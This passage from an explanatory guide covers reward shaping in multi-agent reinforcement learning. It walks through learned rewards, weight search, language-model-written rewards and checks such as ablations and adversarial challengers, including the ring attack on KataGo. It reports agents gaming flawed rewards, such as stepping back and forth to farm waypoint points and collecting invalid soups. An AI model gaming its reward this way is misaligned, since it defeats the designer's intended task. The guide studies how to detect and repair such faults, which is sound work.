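of being the better one. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities agree with the original ranking. The agents then learn from the new reward and produce new segments, and the process repeats.

The experiments used a cooperative task in which 8 to 32 agents travelled to assigned goals on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles. An agent earned 0.01 for each waypoint it reached on its route, but received the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. With 16 agents that learned independently, the total original reward reached about 2,156 with *ARMS*, 1,307 with a potential-based term and 1,213 without shaping. When the agents received the original reward at every step, the learned reward had no advantage.

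Despite these totals, the agents rarely reached their goals. They had learned to step back and forth, which earned the waypoint reward repeatedly. In a game of 256 steps, the 16 agents reached about half a goal between them. Increasing random exploration raised this to about eight goals, still only half a goal per agent. The flaw was in the original reward, so a network trained to reproduce that reward's ranking could not correct it.

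A reward for winning would not have this flaw, but it would be hard to use for ranking segments. The segments in *ARMS* last 16 steps, while a five-minute game of capture the flag lasts 4,500. Only about one segment in 280 would include the result, and nearly all the others would tie. Comparing whole games would avoid the ties but bring back the problem of assigning credit over a long game.

### Many weights for unfamiliar partners

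Sometimes a designer can't know which weights the other agents trained with. Cars from two companies may both aim to arrive safely but value speed differently, and each company's cars may get used to their own driving style. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) studied this problem using Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver meals together.

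They used six shaping terms, such as rewards for putting an ingredient in a pot or being near a dish dispenser, each with a weight from 0 to 10. They chose ten sets of weights and trained a population of agents with each. From each population they took one agent that had learned to work with all the others. The ten agents voted on every action. The table gives their average score on the task itself when paired with unfamiliar partners that had trained with randomly chosen weights.

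| How the ten sets of weights were chosen | Open kitchen | First divided kitchen | Second divided kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with standard weights, no voting | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Standard weights for all ten | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| At random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| By a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| By a network that predicts scores | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Evenly spread | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

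Voting alone accounts for much of the improvement, but using different weights also helped in every kitchen. The evenly spread sets did about as well as those chosen by the prediction network, without needing earlier results. To make them, Powell and colleagues divided the range of each weight into ten equal bands and used each band once. Purely random sets can leave gaps or include near-duplicates.

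The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received 41 earlier sets of weights with their results, and the code for the game and the agent. In all three kitchens, it still did worse than the prediction network, which had learned from the same results.

### When a language model writes the reward

A language model can also write the reward terms themselves. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and let a model turn it into reward code. One of its example descriptions is that robots should work together efficiently without collisions. This is easier to write than a formula, but the reward still has to specify how much delay is acceptable to avoid a collision, and the model has to choose this if the person doesn't.

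The instructions can also introduce mistakes. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for training several robots together, gives a language model a failed reward function and advice on how to improve it. Under the prompt, the total reward must be an integer between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this allows only 0 and 1, which would rule out most dense rewards.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* tests this more directly, in the kitchen where one chef has to pass ingredients to the other. The built-in reward gave 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even one that nobody had ordered. In 150 test games, agents trained with this reward delivered 407 soups, all invalid. Of these, 386 contained one onion instead of the required three.

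The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could revise the reward code and run short training tests. It also received measurements of what the reward encouraged. In recorded situations, a program compared the reward for an action with the reward for standing still. The table shows the main revisions, each tested in one training run.

| Reward | Extra reward for picking up an invalid soup | Score |
|---|---|---|
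| Built-in | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| With penalties for invalid soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| With shared credit for placing ingredients | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| With the pickup reward corrected | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| With credit for the supplier when a valid soup is collected as well | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalising invalid soups removed the bad incentive but did not give the chefs enough guidance to make a valid one. They began to succeed only once they shared credit for the earlier steps.

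In new training runs with five seeds, the final reward averaged 87.2, compared with 65.6 for a hand-made reward that both chefs shared. The same language model without the measurements produced a reward that averaged 37.3. The lead over the hand-made reward is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −8.8 to 50.3. In a second kitchen, the model did almost as well without the measurements (372.1) as with them (380.4), and both rewards scored far above the hand-made one (194.8). The model ran only one search for each method and kitchen, so another search could have ranked the methods differently.

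People still had to design the measurements, including the rule for which soups were valid, so the model's success depended partly on someone knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

### What the designer still has to choose

These methods can save a designer from guessing whether a flag is worth 1 point or 2, but they need a target to optimise. In population-based training, the target is usually the win rate within the population, and agents can do well against each other but still be weak against outsiders. Results against a fixed set of test opponents can also be a poor target. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), in which a language model rewrites game strategies rather than rewards, points out that fixed evaluators become unreliable as the strategies improve. It is safer to choose weights using a changing set of opponents and then test the agents against opponents that were not used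 to choose them.

Choosing weights by win rate is also unsuitable for terms that encourage behaviour winning does not require. If a penalty for dangerous driving makes a racing agent slower, agents with a smaller penalty will tend to win more races, and others will copy them. The population may then lose the restraint that the designer added. The designer can prevent this by fixing the weights of such terms, or by counting good conduct as well as wins when selecting which agents to copy.

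Population-based training is rarely worth the effort for two or three reward terms. A designer can first work out what each weight implies, such as how much damage an agent should accept to land a blow, and then try several evenly spaced sets of weights with more than one seed each. Population-based training makes more sense when there are many terms, their best weights probably change during training, and the project has the resources to train dozens of agents anyway.

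## Finding out what a term did to the learned behaviour

The designer has to find out what each term did to the agents, whether a person, a search or a language model chose the weights. The five checks below build on one another, starting with a fair score, moving on to comparisons between runs, and ending with a closer look at how the agents play.

### Score the agents on the game reward alone

The training reward includes the term under test, so it favours agents that have learned to collect that term. The designer should instead score every agent on the game reward, after lifting any temporary restrictions such as the lane assignments in Dota 2.

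Training reward can mislead even within a single run if the weights on the reward terms change. In the simplified Sumo match, a humanoid that stands until the draw has a return of 918 at the start of annealing and −82 at the end, although its behaviour is the same.

The program should still log each term separately, because a term with the wrong sign or size is much easier to spot in its own graph than in a graph of the total. If a term encourages behaviour that winning does not require, the game reward shows only how much that behaviour reduces wins, so the designer has to measure the behaviour itself.

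### Train matched runs with and without the term

An ablation compares training runs that should differ only in whether the reward includes the term. If the term supplies most of the reward, removing it also makes the total much smaller, which can change how fast some algorithms learn. The designer may need to adjust the learning settings for each version before comparing them.

One run with the term and one without it are not enough to establish its effect, however many games the two agents play. A match of 1,000 games gives a win rate between those two agents with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but training with another seed might reverse the result. Training at more than one budget also matters because a term may speed up learning without improving the final agent. The shrinking lead of the shaped agents in Generals.io is an example.

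The designer also has to decide what counts as an equal budget. The volunteer project that trains KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, rates its networks at equal amounts of search. This favours large, slow networks, and the project estimates that doubling a network's speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo. The same issue applies to difference rewards, because replaying steps takes extra computation. A designer should compare them with a shared reward both at equal computing time and after equal numbers of games.

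### Let the runs play each other and outsiders

A self-play score stays level however much both sides improve, so the designer should play the agents from every run with the term against the agents from every run without it. Four seeds of each give 16 pairings, enough to see whether one unusual run accounts for the difference.

Agents trained in the same project can share a weakness that none of them exploits. According to KataGo's ratings page, its figures may be mildly inflated because the networks only play each other. The agents therefore also need to play opponents from outside the project.

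OpenAI describes three ways human players learned to beat its one-against-one Dota 2 agent. Some lured dozens of creeps into chasing them around the map until the agent's tower fell. Others bought two items that made them faster at the start, which led to an early kill. A few highly skilled players landed several difficult attacks in quick succession. The first method exposes a gap in the agent's experience, whereas the last comes closer to beating it through skill. OpenAI later let the public play against its five-hero team for four days to learn how exploitable it was.

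Outside opponents are most informative if they differ from the training opponents. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains agents to defend a computer system against attackers whose timing depends on a setting called the phase. A defender trained against a phase of 4 did well against unseen attackers with a phase of 8, but less well against some with a phase of 6. Testing it only against phases that were multiples of 4 would have made it look more general than it was.

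### Count what the agents do

A win rate shows whether a term made the agents stronger, but not how it changed their play. Baker and colleagues point out that a rising Elo rating doesn't show whether agents have learned a new skill or improved an old one. In hide-and-seek, they therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. The number of boxes locked during the preparation phase rose when hiders learned to prevent box surfing. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, which suggests that they divided the work.

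Event counts should be divided by the number of times the event could have occurred. Suppose a racing agent without a collision penalty attempts 12 overtakes per race and has 6 collisions while overtaking. With the penalty, it attempts 2 and has 2 collisions. Collisions per race have fallen by two-thirds because the agent has learned to overtake less often, but collisions per attempt have doubled.

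The counting rule should also differ from the rule in the reward, because otherwise both will miss the same cases. A count of cars touching the stop line would have missed the drivers in Tartu who went around it on red, whereas CARLA's separate rule caught them. Useful things to count include collisions, exits, draws, game length and how often each term applies. The designer should then watch some of the games with unusual counts, because a change in a count may not show what the agents were doing.

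### A strong agent with a faulty reward

OpenAI's Dota 2 agents had a strong record despite the bug that penalised them for reaching level 25. In June 2018, the team of five agents won all its games against three amateur teams. The players on one of those teams ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles but had never played as a team. The agents also won two of their first three games against each of two teams whose players trained together, one of them semi-professional.

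Level 25 was then the highest level a hero could reach, and many games end before anyone gets there, which may be why the bug did not prevent strong play. The bug may also have encouraged the agents to win quickly, as they tended to do, but OpenAI did not report such a link. In self-play, the opponents had the same faulty reward, so they also tended to avoid level 25 and were poor at exploiting the resulting weakness.

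OpenAI compared the buggy training run with one in which it had fixed several bugs, including rare crashes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the level-25 penalty. An otherwise identical run without that penalty would have isolated it. A graph of the penalty alone would probably have revealed the bug sooner than any match result.

*Jsevillamol's Shortform* treats the episode as a hint, though a "hardly conclusive" one, that small errors in a reward may do less damage than people often assume. It proposes distorting a reward on purpose to see when the behaviour breaks down. This would also test the designer's checks, since checks that miss a deliberate fault are unlikely to catch a similar accidental one.

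### Train an opponent to beat the finished agent

The last check is to freeze the finished agent and train a challenger only to beat it. Littman's soccer policies lost to challengers trained this way. Since the frozen agent no longer learns, an ordinary single-agent algorithm can train the challenger. The challenger should receive the game reward without the term under test, and the training should be repeated with several seeds because the designer wants the worst case rather than the average.

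To find out whether a particular term caused a weakness, the designer should train challengers on the same budget against agents trained with the term and agents trained without it. If the challengers beat both kinds equally often, the term is probably not the cause.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied this test to the simulated agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that earlier work of this kind had chosen opponents from past versions without studying exploitability. The original agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each challenger trained for 20 million steps, about eight hours on four processor cores, and received a reward only for the result.

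In You Shall Not Pass, the challenger never stood up, yet it stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The challenger lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Lying down was not enough by itself, since a lifeless body that applied no force won less than 1% of games. When Gleave and colleagues hid the challenger's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so it had been falling because it could see the challenger.

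The challenger in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, and it did better than normal goalkeepers against the median kicker. These kickers were unreliable, since random and lifeless goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of their games. In humanoid Sumo, where falling means losing, the challenger knelt in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of games against one wrestler, but 62% and 45% against two others, where normal opponents did better. Gleave and colleagues counted a fall before any contact as a loss, but it had counted as a draw when the wrestlers were trained. Since the wrestlers had been penalised as much for a draw as for a loss, their training already strongly discouraged falling.

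These agents finished training on the game reward alone, so leftover bonuses for standing can't explain the failures. Gleave and colleagues did not test whether agents that keep a dense reward are easier or harder to exploit.

### A learned strategy against superhuman Go programs

The simulated bodies were clumsy by human standards, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this with KataGo, which learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. KataGo also trains on extra targets, such as the opponent's next move, which speed up learning but aren't used to choose its moves.

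Wang and colleagues trained challengers from random weights, first against older versions of KataGo and then against newer ones that searched more. The first challenger won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. They patched KataGo to prevent this and trained again. The new challenger got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% when it searched ten million. Training this challenger took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

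The challenger beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so its wins come from an exploit rather than ordinary strength. A loss to a strong outsider can be less revealing. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start and seems to have won through ordinary good play.

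The ring strategy also works against other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and human experts can learn it. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, suggests a reason. Go players judge whether a group of stones is safe partly by the empty points, called eyes, that it surrounds. A rule of thumb for recognising real eyes works for most groups but fails when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, and neither copy of the network can exploit the mistake, so the network seldom receives the loss that would correct it.

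### What the defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developers had introduced the first, starting a small share of self-play games from hand-made positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and a challenger in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives the results of new or retrained challengers. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project.

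| Version | Challenger's method | Positions searched per move | Challenger's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | Making KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final challenger of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
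| The same | Ring, separately trained challenger | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the challengers KataGo had already played. They also made some new attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% with more search shows. But Tseng and colleagues still found a successful attack on every version, usually a variation on the ring that a person could answer as easily as the original.

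Gleave and colleagues had seen the same pattern in You Shall Not Pass. Retraining the runner cut the old challenger's win rate to about 10%, but new challengers learned to trip the runner and won at least as often as the first had. Retraining can also damage ordinary play, and a runner retrained only against the challenger lost its skill against a normal blocker. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents retrained against three attackers failed to converge and got worse at their normal task.

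A challenger's failure to beat an agent is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. In the nine rounds, three challengers did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, probably because they got stuck in training. The final challenger beat those same versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a supplement that needs less computation. It searches for situations where an agent plays badly, and it doesn't require training a challenger.

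Wu said in the interview with Go Magic that by March 2026 KataGo correctly judged most of the ring positions it had once misjudged, but that the underlying problem was "still unsolved". 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August the Go champion Ke Jie said people could beat the best programs by "playing dumb", a method first found with weak AI opponents. Ke made these remarks in a livestream, and they are weaker evidence than a controlled match. KataGo has since adopted transformers, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says misread complicated fights less often. The ring strategy beat an earlier transformer, so the new networks need to be tested against it too.

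These results show a limit to removing shaping terms. Agents rewarded only for winning aren't distracted from winning, but they can learn to correct only the mistakes that their opponents punish. The remedy for KataGo's weakness is more varied opponents or starting positions rather than another bonus.

### From symptom to repair

Before changing a reward, the designer should replay a failure and check what reward the agent received. KataGo receives the reward for a loss when it loses its ring of stones, so the reward is correct and its training experience was too narrow, but the reward is at fault if a wrestler collects points while standing still.

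The table lists a repair to try first for each common symptom. After trying one, the designer should repeat the matched runs, because a repair can create a new fault.

| Symptom | Probable fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering: an agent stays in a rewarding state and doesn't finish the game | A bonus for every step is worth more than winning soon | Anneal the bonus to zero |
| Farming a bonus: an agent repeats an action, such as approaching and retreating | The agent gains for progress but loses nothing for undoing it | Replace the bonus with a potential-based term, with a final potential of zero |
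| Both teams profiting: their total rewards rise together and few games have a winner | Both teams can collect the same bonus by leaving each other alone | Subtract the opponents' average reward |
| Passivity: an agent avoids contact or never tries to overtake | A penalty is too large or applies whoever is at fault | Limit the penalty to events the agent probably caused, then lower its weight if necessary |
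| Skirting a penalised line: violations fall but the unwanted conduct continues | The penalty detects a sign of the conduct, such as touching a line, instead of the conduct itself | Redefine the event before raising the penalty |
| Losing to a challenger that can hardly play | The training opponents were too similar | Add varied opponents and starting positions, then train a new challenger |
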